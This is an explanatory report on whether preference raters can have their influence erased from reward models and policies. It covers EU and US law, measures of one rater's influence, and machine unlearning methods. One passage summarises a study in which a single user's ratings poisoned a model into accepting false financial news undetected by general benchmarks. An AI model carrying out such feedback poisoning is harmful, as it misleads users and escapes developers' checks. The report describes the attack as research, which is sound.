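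In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), CNIL accepts that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. This does little to help a rater, because the right to erasure covers data about the person making the request. Information about a politician in the model's weights does not give a rater a claim over the policy.

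CNIL also applies Article 11 to models. A developer that cannot identify someone within its model can tell her so, and she can respond with prompts that reveal her data. The doctor might do this by asking the chatbot about the complaint, but no obvious prompt would reveal a rater's click.

### What CNIL expects when the model contains personal data

CNIL holds that people's rights apply to a model that is not anonymous, but that a developer can refuse a disproportionate request. Judging whether a request is disproportionate means weighing the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person if the model reveals it against the feasibility of complying, the cost of the computing power and staff needed for retraining, and the environmental impact.

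In one CNIL example, a public figure asks a developer to remove them from a large language model trained on many public sources, and the developer can in principle refuse because retraining would be so expensive. In another, a model built for insurance companies reveals how much someone received for a claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution.

The harm to a rater would depend on what the model could reveal about her. A preference between two poems is harmless, but a ranking of answers about immigration, with her reasons, could reveal her political views. The cost of retraining is a weaker excuse for a reward model than for a large language model trained from scratch, because training a reward model usually takes far less computing power. The excuse is stronger if the request also covers a policy trained against that reward model.

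CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy when the developer still has the training data. The developer can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. The usual one-month deadline applies, but CNIL accepts that the extent of the retraining can justify the two-month extension. Suppose a rater withdraws on 10 January and the lab plans to retrain its reward model on 1 April. The lab must reply by 10 February. If an extension is justified, the deadline moves to 10 April, and the April model can leave out her comparisons. If the lab does not plan to retrain until July, CNIL suggests using filters in the meantime.

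Filters check a system's outputs and block or alter personal data without changing the model. CNIL prefers filters that catch any personal data over a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. A blacklist needs protection, and its effect on the outputs can make it easier to work out who is listed. Filters offer raters very little. A filter could stop a chatbot from printing a rater's name or written reasons, but it could not remove a slight preference for shorter answers that the model had partly learned from her.

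CNIL also recommends that a company tell people whether it took their request to be about the dataset or the model, and what it has done. A lab that has deleted a rater's comparisons but left its current reward model unchanged should tell her so, and should also tell her if it cannot rule out that the model has memorised her data. A refusal may not be final, because if techniques for removing data from models improve, CNIL expects developers to grant requests they can now refuse.

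### Telling others who received the data

Under Article 19, a company that erases a rater's comparisons must notify every recipient of them, and must tell the rater who the recipients are if she asks. A vendor that sold her comparisons to three labs would have to notify all three, and each lab would then have to work out whether it must erase its own copy.

Notifying recipients is much harder when a dataset is public, because people may have downloaded it without leaving contact details. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has made the data public to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers of the request. CNIL recommends that companies distribute datasets through a programming interface where possible, or at least log downloads. It also suggests a licence term that obliges people who reuse the data to pass on the effects of an erasure.

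Article 19 can also require the company to notify people who received the reward model, but only if the model is not anonymous, because sharing an anonymous model does not disclose the rater's personal data. After retraining a model that contains personal data, the developer should give its users the new version. CNIL suggests requiring users by contract to keep the model up to date if necessary.

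### Why influence might matter anyway

Even if nobody can ever extract a rater's choices from the model, she can still object to how the company uses them. She might withdraw because the company has started selling its models to the military, or because those models now do the work she used to be paid for. If consent is supposed to give people control over how others use their data, it seems odd that the company can keep benefiting from her judgement after she withdraws, as long as it finished training first.

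This argument has a possible basis in the GDPR, because information can relate to a person through its effect on her. But the EDPB requires a concrete possibility that she will be treated differently from other people as a result of the processing. A reward model scores a response the same way whoever reads it. An annotator who loses work to an AI model is affected in the same way as colleagues whose ratings were never used in training it.

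The argument is stronger as a moral one, but how much stronger depends on how far she influenced the model and what the company told her. If she was one rater among thousands and barely changed the model, it is hard to justify discarding it when it also reflects the work of people who are happy for the company to use their ratings. Her objection is more persuasive if hundreds of raters withdraw together. It is also more persuasive if the company misled her about how it would use her ratings, because the company then gained something it might not have obtained honestly. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models after this kind of deception.

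### Model deletion in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the FTC, its consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive people. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none of them until at least October 2019. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum misled users about facial recognition and combined millions of faces from their photos with public datasets to develop its own technology, which it used in services sold to businesses.

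The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with Ever users' photos or videos. A model had to be deleted if the company had used the photos to develop it, whether or not anyone could recover a photo or identify a user from the model, unlike under the EDPB's test. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction" to earlier settlements, as the JOLT Digest reported. The FTC made the settlement final that May.

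The FTC has since obtained similar orders. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the doorbell company Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. Later that year the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete algorithms developed from images it had collected for facial recognition in its shops.

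These orders do not give a rater a right to have a model deleted. The FTC decides which cases to bring, and each case began with an alleged violation of the law, not with withdrawn consent. The orders matter most when a company makes promises about withdrawal. A lab that promises to delete ratings on request but secretly keeps training on them would be in a position similar to Everalbum's. Telling raters truthfully that existing models will remain in use would not deceive them on that point.

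California residents have a right to have businesses delete personal information collected from them. AB 1008, a state law in force since January 2025, clarified that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This rules out a blanket defence like Hamburg's, that a language model cannot contain personal data. The law probably does not cover an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a score. It more plausibly covers a policy model that could repeat a rater's written reasons.

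AB 1008 does not explain how a business should delete information from a model. Under the state's privacy regulations, a business can comply with a deletion request by aggregating the information or making it impossible to link to the person, and a lab could argue that training a reward model on thousands of people's choices has already done this. Another exception covers purely internal uses that a person would reasonably expect from her relationship with the business. As with legitimate interests, a lab could use that exception more easily against a paid annotator than against a chatbot user who clicked thumbs up.

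## How much does one rater change a reward model?

One rater among thousands usually changes a reward model very little. But she can change it a lot if she supplied a large share of the comparisons, disagreed with the other raters, or judged a topic that few others covered.

### A reward model with one number

Suppose a reward model learns only how much people prefer responses in style A to responses in style B. Its single parameter is the gap between the two styles' scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap that best fits the raters' choices is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. If 600 of 1,000 comparisons favour A, the gap is ln(600/400) = 0.405, and the model predicts that a rater will choose A 60% of the time.

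The table gives the result of retraining this model without one rater. The last row is a separate example about a rare topic with only 12 comparisons.

| Rater who withdraws | Votes for A and B, before → after | Score gap | Predicted choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 votes, all for A | 600–400 → 590–400 | 0.405 → 0.389 | 60% → 59.6% |
| 200 votes, all for A | 600–400 → 400–400 | 0.405 → 0 | 60% → 50% |
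| 200 votes, 120 for A and 80 for B | 600–400 → 480–320 | 0.405 → 0.405 | 60% → 60% |
| Rare topic: 7 votes, all for A | 9–3 → 2–3 | +1.10 → −0.41 | 75% → 40% |

The second and third raters each supplied a fifth of the data. Removing the second leaves the model with no preference because she always chose A, while removing the third changes nothing because she chose A as often as everyone else. The rater in the last row gave only seven votes, which would have little effect among 1,000 but were most of the evidence on her topic. Without them, the model prefers B.

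A real reward model has billions of weights and uses the same ones for every topic, so a rater's choices between poems can affect how the model scores emails. On a rare topic, the model also uses what it learned from other topics, which may soften a reversal like the one in the last row.

Removing a rater can also improve the model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) divided a preference dataset into ten equal parts, sorted by an estimate of how clearly the chosen response was better, and trained a separate reward model on each part. Models trained on the parts where the estimate favoured the rejected response did worse than random guessing on validation data. Models trained where it favoured neither response did about as well as guessing. Losing a rater who mostly chose the response estimated to be worse would therefore help the developer, while losing one who mostly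 chose between responses estimated to be about equally good would make little difference.

Small changes matter most when two scores are nearly equal. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model to score chatbots. On Arena's leaderboard, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Changing the leader on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would affect the rankings most, so removing a typical pair would have far less effect. Still, one visitor could have cast both of the Arena votes. A reward model also has to score many pairs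 of almost equally good responses, and a tiny shift in their scores can reverse their order.

Some of a rater's effect is chance. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If the first rater in the table judged her ten pairs again and switched to B on three of them, the gap would fall from 0.405 to 0.393. Deleting all her votes lowers it to 0.389, so her withdrawal would change the model only slightly more than those three switched answers would.

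### How the work is divided among raters

Early RLHF projects relied on small groups. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when the company picked out its most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. At that rate, each would have supplied about 1,760 of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the project's first dataset.

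OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). If they had split the work evenly, each would have done 2.5% of it. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to balance the first. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. OpenAI averaged the loss over each ranking's comparisons, so a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four. Counting comparisons would therefore overstate the influence of a contractor who did many long rankings.

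Several later datasets spread the work much more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked each person for six conversations, and the average participant supplied less than 0.1% of the data. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should disclose, limited each of its 599 annotators to one batch of six samples. Zhang and colleagues report that the busiest annotator in Meta's dataset completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. If that person made as many comparisons per conversation as the median annotator, the total would be about 640, or under 0.3% of the dataset.

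If 100 raters withdrew together, they could noticeably change a reward model even if none of them could do so alone. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of their participants at random and ranked 21 language models by each group's ratings. The rankings varied so much between draws that the top ten models were hard to separate. A group withdrawal could have a larger effect than removing 100 raters at random, because people who leave for the same reason may also have similar preferences.

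Under NVIDIA's cleaning rules, one person's withdrawal can remove other people's ratings from the training set or add some back. Wang and colleagues discarded any sample if one annotator marked both responses as invalid, so a clean retrain without that annotator might have to restore the other annotators' ratings of it.

Outsiders can't calculate one rater's share of the preference data for the leading commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A few early projects disclosed using 30 to 40 people, but the documentation for recent models didn't include the number. Meta disclosed that it collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them. Chalkidis also found that developers increasingly train on data written by models, which probably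 reduces any one person's share.

### Estimating influence without retraining

The most direct way to measure a rater's effect is to retrain the model without her comparisons, but doing this for thousands of raters would take a great deal of computation. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect with less computation by calculating how the model's weights would shift if one comparison counted slightly more or less in training.

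The calculation starts with the direction in which training on the comparison moves the weights. It then adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights, since a comparison shifts them further where there is little other evidence. Finally, it converts the shift into a change in something the developer cares about, such as the model's error on a set of trusted comparisons. Adding up the results for all of a rater's comparisons estimates her total influence.

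In the one-parameter model, an influence function estimates a new gap of 0.389 after removing the rater with 10 votes among 1,000, which is correct to three decimal places. For the rater who gave 200 votes to A, it estimates 0.07 when the true answer is 0. On the rare topic, it estimates +0.32 when the true answer is −0.41, so even the direction of the preference is wrong. The method assumes that the effect of removing a whole vote is a scaled-up version of the effect of a tiny change in its weight, and this assumption is least accurate for the raters whose removal changes the model most.

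In a large model, the hardest part is calculating how strongly the other data constrains millions of weights. Min and colleagues approximated this and compressed the record of each comparison's push on the weights from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the records for 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, and calculating all the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

The researchers tested the method on reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one set they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then estimated how much each comparison increased the model's error on trusted examples without the bias, and flagged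 the comparisons that increased it most.

The method gave a reversed label a more suspicious score than an unaltered one 80% of the time for the length bias and 71% of the time for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. The other scoring methods tested reached about 60%.

The method also found errors in Anthropic's original labels. People reviewed the 100 comparisons that the length-bias test flagged as most harmful. They judged 47 of the labels wrong and 38 correct, and called the other 15 comparisons ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 labels wrong. A high influence score is therefore a reason to recheck a comparison, but it does not prove that the rater made a mistake.

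These experiments scored individual comparisons and did not add up the scores for each rater. A developer that kept rater IDs could add them up, but the totals would depend on the trusted examples it chose. When Min and colleagues took those examples from a different dataset, the detection rate fell to 62%. They also could not check their estimates against exact influence values, which are infeasible to calculate for a model this large, and they warn that errors may grow with model size. Influence scores are better suited to finding raters who might matter than to measuring exactly how much one rater changed the model. Some researchers also use such estimates to try to undo a comparison's effect.

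### When one user tries to change a model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested how far a single user could deliberately change a language model using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model accept false financial news. After training, they asked it multiple-choice questions and counted how often it gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

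| Ordinary ratings in the training data | False answers without the attacker | With 1,000 of the attacker's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Each figure combines 240 training runs. A few hundred ratings from the attacker had a large effect, and 10,000 ordinary ratings did not cancel it. The model's score on a test of general knowledge stayed at about 60%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the change.

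The ordinary ratings probably did little to counter the attack because they were about unrelated subjects. As with the 12 comparisons on a rare topic, one person had supplied nearly all the evidence on a narrow question.

An ordinary rater who withdraws is unlikely to have had this much influence. The attacker designed the ratings to change the model and supplied a third of the data in the first row and 9% in the second, far more than a typical annotator contributed to Meta's dataset. The model was small by current standards and gave many false answers even without the attack. Hilel and colleagues trained it directly on the ratings, with no separate reward model, so their figures do not measure how much a reward model would have changed. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also persists under DPO.

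### One rater compared with the luck of a training run

If a lab retrains a reward model without one rater's comparisons, some of the change may be random, because two runs on identical data can differ. To isolate the rater's effect, the lab could train several models with her comparisons and several without, changing the random seed each time, and check whether models differ more between the two groups than within them. Nobody appears to have published this test for a single rater.

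OpenAI came closest to measuring one rater's effect when it divided its InstructGPT raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, using three random seeds. These models predicted the excluded group's choices with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the raters whose data they had trained on.

Including a group's data improved a model's predictions of that group's choices by only about three percentage points. The model could learn most of what it needed to predict those choices from the other raters' data. A group would have contained about eight people if all 40 contractors took part. Removing one person's data would probably change the model's overall accuracy by less than three points, perhaps too little to distinguish from the variation between runs. The published margins do not isolate the variation caused by the seeds.

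Average accuracy can also hide differences between reward models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of its data, then trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy's responses similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. Two reward models can therefore agree on ordinary responses but disagree on those a policy learns to produce.

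A lab that wants to know whether a withdrawn rater mattered should compare the models' scores on prompts like the ones she judged, as well as their overall accuracy. This is especially important if few other people judged those prompts. On a rare topic, her effect could be larger than the variation between runs even if the average score hardly changes.

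## Can a rater's influence be removed from a reward model?

A developer can remove a rater's influence from a reward model by retraining the model without her comparisons. This is usually practical, but researchers have developed methods that need less computation because they edit the existing weights. The best of these methods works well for raters who had little effect on the model, but it is least accurate for those who changed it most.

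### What counts as removal

Because training is partly random, the formal definitions compare the range of models that two procedures could produce. Let D be the full dataset, W the withdrawn rater's comparisons and A the training procedure. A(D) is then the original reward model and A(D − W) is the clean retrain. An unlearning procedure U takes the original model and W, and returns an edited model. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call U exact if, for every possible W:

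U(A(D), W) has the same distribution as A(D − W)

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers, ε and δ, limit. For every set T of possible models:

P(edited model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(clean retrain is in T) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. T could be all the reward models that prefer long answers to short ones. Suppose a clean retrain has a 10% chance of producing such a model. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, the chance that unlearning produces one must be between 9% and 11%. If ε is 1, the range is 3.7% to 27%. A positive δ permits a small additional gap. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

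Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* that bringing the weights close to those of a clean retrain is not enough to meet this standard. Suppose only one rater judged responses written in verse, and the model's weight for verse starts at zero. A clean retrain would leave it at zero. An edit that reduces it to 0.001 comes very close, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the data included ratings of verse.

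Many methods that researchers call approximate unlearning have no proven ε or δ. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) calls them "empirical unlearning". Their developers can only test whether an edited model seems to behave like a retrained one.

### Training the reward model again

Retraining means running the original training procedure on the remaining comparisons, without using the old weights. By definition, this removes the rater's influence exactly, and it works for any type of model and any number of withdrawals.

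*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining computationally prohibitive for modern large language models. That objection is much weaker for a reward model, because the developer only has to repeat the last and smallest part of its training.

A rough calculation shows how long training a reward model might take. Suppose the model has 8 billion weights and the dataset has 40,000 comparisons. Each comparison has two responses, and each response together with its prompt has 1,000 tokens, so one pass over the dataset covers 80 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 4 × 10^18 operations in total. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, would need less than three hours for this if it sustained 400 trillion operations per second.

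Training a policy of the same size against this reward model would take about 12 operations per weight for each token, twice as many as training the reward model. These operations cover generating the token with the policy, scoring it with the reward model, computing its probability under the starting model for comparison, and updating the policy. If reinforcement learning uses 400,000 responses of the same length, it takes about ten times as much computation as training the reward model. Training the underlying language model on 8 trillion tokens would take 100,000 times as much as training the reward model.

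Larger projects need more computing, but a large developer can still manage them. With 70 billion weights and the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2, the same calculation gives about 800 GPU-hours. On a smaller scale, Min and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion weights on a single workstation GPU, making four passes over 15,000 comparisons. To reduce the computing needed, they adjusted only about 42 million added weights. A developer also has to test the new reward model before using it, which takes staff time.

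The developer can retrain the model only if it has kept the necessary data and code. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) describes the need to store the full dataset as retraining's main drawback. The developer also needs rater IDs, or a vendor who can supply them, to find the comparisons to leave out. If it cleaned its data as NVIDIA did, it needs the raw ratings and the cleaning code to repeat that step without the rater's ratings.

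Finally, retraining requires the training code, the settings and the starting model, which must also be free of the rater's influence. If the developer built the reward model on an earlier chatbot that had already learned from her ratings, retraining from that chatbot would leave some of her influence in place. Retraining does not require the original random seed, because exact unlearning only requires the same distribution of models that training without her ratings would produce.

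### Correcting the weights in one step

When training finishes, the pushes that all the comparisons exert on the weights roughly cancel out. Taking away one rater's comparisons upsets this balance. The one-step correction estimates how far the weights would have to move to restore it:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ g

Here g is the sum of the gradients of the removed comparisons' losses, which measure how those losses change with the weights. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian of the loss on the remaining comparisons. The Hessian is a matrix that measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change.

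For example, in the one-parameter model from earlier, 600 votes for A and 400 for B give A a 60% chance of winning and a score gap of 0.4055. Each vote for A has a gradient of −0.4, so the ten being removed sum to g = −4. Each remaining vote adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the Hessian, so the 990 votes give H = 237.6. The gap therefore moves by −4/237.6, or −0.0168, to 0.3886. Retraining without the ten votes gives 0.3887.

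| Rater who withdraws | Original gap | Clean retrain | Influence function | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 votes, all for A | 0.4055 | 0.3887 | 0.3888 | 0.3886 |
| 200 of 1,000 votes, all for A | 0.405 | 0 | 0.072 | −0.011 |
| 7 of 12 votes on a rare topic, all for A | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.32 | −0.77 |

An influence function uses almost the same formula, but its Hessian still includes the removed comparisons. It therefore overstates how tightly the remaining data constrain the model and underestimates the change. Leaving those comparisons out of the Hessian gives a much better estimate for the rater with 200 votes. On the rare topic, the corrected estimate moves in the right direction but too far, giving A a 32% chance of winning when retraining without them would give 40%.

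The correction is therefore least accurate when the removed rater had the most influence on the model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) restates a bound from earlier work by Sekhari and colleagues, in which the maximum error grows with the square of the share of data removed. The table fits this pattern, since removing 200 votes instead of 10 multiplies the share by 20 and the error by about 400, from 0.00003 to 0.011.

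The overshoot happens because the correction uses the Hessian at the old weights, but the Hessian changes as the weights move. Repeating the calculation at the new weights helps. On the rare topic, a second step gives −0.38 and a third gives the correct value, −0.41. But every extra step needs gradients from all the remaining comparisons, so a developer who keeps taking steps is effectively retraining the model.

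For most raters in a large dataset, one step should be accurate if the model is simple enough. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, studied logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that, on idealised data, the average error is roughly proportional to kd/n², where k is the number of examples removed, d the number of weights and n the size of the dataset. Doubling the dataset would cut the error to about a quarter. The proof assumes that k and d are far smaller than the square root of n, which is about 316 for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect a sudden change outside that range, but a reward model with billions of weights is far outside it.

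Such a model also makes the calculation impractical, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. A final layer with 4,096 weights gives about 17 million entries, which a laptop can store. The 42 million weights that Min and colleagues trained would give about 1.8 × 10^15 entries, or roughly 7,000 terabytes. Each withdrawal also needs a new inverse, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes, whereas an influence function can reuse the same one. Researchers can approximate the Hessian, but this adds another source of error.

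### Why a guarantee fits the final layer

Guo and colleagues turned the one-step correction into certified removal, a method with a proven ε and δ. After the correction, the gradients from the remaining data still don't sum exactly to zero, and the small remainder could reveal something about the removed example. To hide it, the developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training. Each removal uses up part of a fixed error budget, and once the budget is gone, the developer has to retrain. A developer cannot add this protection to a reward model already trained in the usual way.

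In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a removal from a classifier of film reviews built on a public language model took 0.07 seconds, compared with 61.5 seconds for retraining. But the added noise can reduce accuracy. On a scene-recognition task, a version that could support more than 10,000 removals scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. In another classifier, removing oddly shaped handwritten digits required larger corrections than removing typical ones. The influence of a rater with unusual preferences could be harder to remove for the same reason.

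The proof requires a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. With the penalty on large weights that Guo and colleagues add, the loss has a single lowest point, where a clean retrain would end. If the gradient remaining after a correction is small, the weights must be close to that point. The loss of a deep neural network has many low points, so a small gradient shows only that the weights are near one of them, and a clean retrain might end at another.

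A reward model does have a convex loss if only its final layer is trained. The lower layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the lower layers stay fixed, fitting those weights to raters' comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so a developer could use certified removal. Usually, though, training also adjusts the lower layers. The rater's comparisons then influence the features as well, and correcting the final layer would not remove that influence.

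Researchers have since extended certified methods to whole networks, but mostly small ones. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of each training update and adds noise until it meets the required guarantee. One of the networks it tests has about 4,000 weights, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model has about two million times as many. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several newer approaches but still treats non-convex losses as a key barrier.

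Some of these methods may also be limited in how much time they can save, because their guarantees must hold for any starting weights, even random ones. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that if a few steps could turn any starting model into a good one, they could also train a good model from scratch. Retraining would then be just as quick. The definition of unlearning does not require such a strict guarantee, so weaker ones might still save time.

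### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to edit a model. It reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on the removed comparisons. It takes little compute because it uses only those comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee that their influence is removed, and it has no clear stopping point.

Suppose a developer uses it to remove the ten votes for A from the one-parameter model, with a step size that initially lowers the gap by 0.004 per step. After four steps the gap is 0.389, which matches a clean retrain. After 100 steps it is about −0.05, so the model slightly prefers B. After 1,000 steps it is about −8.1, and the model gives A a 0.03% chance of winning. With the same step size, removing the seven votes on the rare topic would take about 550 steps.

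The developer cannot work out which number is right from the removed votes alone. If the original data had been 6,000 votes for A and 4,000 for B, the starting gap and every step of gradient ascent would have been the same. But with ten times as much data, removing ten votes should lower the gap only to 0.404, so the first step would overshoot.

Gradient ascent should raise the loss on a removed comparison only to the level it would have in a clean retrain, but the developer doesn't have that retrain to measure. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. The right level may be only slightly above the current loss, because OpenAI's experiment with excluded raters suggests that a clean retrain would probably still agree with most of a typical rater's choices. If gradient ascent continues past that level, it trains the model to disagree with her choices.

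Developers often try to limit the damage from gradient ascent by also training on some of the remaining data. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, tested gradient ascent with and without this extra training on image classifiers, comparing 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either changed the model very little or broke it. On one set of images, some runs of the combined method did better, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

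They also analysed a simplified form of logistic regression in which the removed and remaining examples overlap. In that case, the combined method can move the weights away from the clean retrain, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Raters' comparisons are likely to overlap in this way because people agree about many responses.

### Papers that solve a different problem

Many papers use the words "preference" and "unlearning" together, but most aim to stop a language model from saying certain things. Negative preference optimisation, for example, adapts the DPO loss to treat unwanted text as a rejected response. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for avoiding words related to a target such as Stephen King. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the reverse,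 using unlearning on examples of bad text to bring a model closer to people's preferences.

None of these methods removes a rater's choices from a reward model. A rater who withdraws consent may have written no text that a model could repeat, and a model retrained without her data might still prefer most of the responses she chose. Training a model to avoid those responses would introduce a new preference that nobody expressed.

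Liu and colleagues come closer, because they use a form of gradient ascent to unlearn comparisons from a reward model. But they select comparisons that seem to have caused bad responses, in order to improve those responses. An improved policy doesn't show that the reward model matches one retrained from scratch without those comparisons.

### How the cheaper methods perform on language models

Evidence from language models is discouraging for methods that use only the removed data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, covering instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied the refusal data's position in the training order, then tried to unlearn it with gradient ascent and two variants of negative preference optimisation.

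The results of the same procedure depended heavily on the order of training. In one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent reduced the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In the larger models, the effect on mathematical accuracy differed by over 20% between orders. Unlearning was nearly always slower when the refusals came last. This suggests that it may also be slow in reward models, because training on comparisons is usually their final stage.

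In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then made it unlearn one. In four of the six training orders, only the unlearned wording became less likely. A reward model might likewise lose a rater's preference on the exact pairs she judged but keep it on similar ones.

Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that if two models learned the same data in different orders, gradient ascent makes their predictions diverge exponentially. They conclude that the two cannot both match a single retrained model. This result is less decisive for a developer that knows its own training history, because its clean retrain would follow the same order as the original. But the developer would still have to tune the method to that history without a clean retrain to compare against.

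These experiments removed thousands of text examples, not one person's comparisons, so they don't show how well the methods would remove a single rater's influence. The results also don't apply to methods that use the remaining data, such as the one-step correction.

Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a method that uses the remaining data. They predict what a retrained model would output, then fine-tune the original model to match. On image classifiers, the results came close to those of full retraining. When they used a real retrained model's outputs as the target, the fine-tuning needed less than 5% of the computing power of a full retrain. But to make accurate predictions without a retrained model, they first trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models on different subsets of the data. A faster way of making the predictions used a thousandth of the computing power but gave worse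 results. Training so many models first could be worthwhile if a model receives thousands of removal requests, each too urgent to wait for the next retrain. A developer that can retrain its reward model in a few hours has little reason to do so.

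## Can it be removed from the models trained with that reward model?

A developer can remove a rater's influence from a policy by correcting the reward model and then retraining the policy from a starting model that never learned from her data. Correcting the reward model alone does not change the policy. Every model the developer has since built from that policy would also need retraining, and the developer cannot change copies that other people have downloaded.

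### Why the policy keeps the old scores

A finished policy no longer uses the reward model, so a later correction to the scores has no way of reaching it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give a formula for the policy that would maximise the RLHF objective perfectly:

policy's probability of y = starting model's probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

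Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It cancels out when one response is compared with another, which leaves:

odds of A over B = starting odds × exp( score gap / β )

In the one-parameter reward model, 600 votes for style A and 400 for style B gave a score gap of 0.4055. If the starting model writes in the two styles equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy favours A by exp(4.055), or 57.7 to 1. The table shows how the ideal policy would change if the developer retrained both models without one rater's votes.

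| Rater who withdraws | Score gap | Policy's odds, A to B | Responses in style A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 votes, all for A | 0.405 → 0.389 | 57.7 to 1 → 48.7 to 1 | 98.3% → 98.0% |
| 200 of 1,000 votes, all for A | 0.405 → 0 | 57.7 to 1 → 1 to 1 | 98.3% → 50% |
| 7 of 12 votes on a rare topic, all for A | 1.10 → −0.41 | 59,049 to 1 → 1 to 57.7 | 99.998% → 1.7% |

If the developer corrects only the reward model, the policy stays at the first figure in each row. Deleting the reward model doesn't help either, because the formula also works in reverse. Multiplying β by the logarithm of 57.7 gives the old gap of 0.405, which still reflects the withdrawn rater's votes. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the ideal policy and the reward model "two views of the same object".

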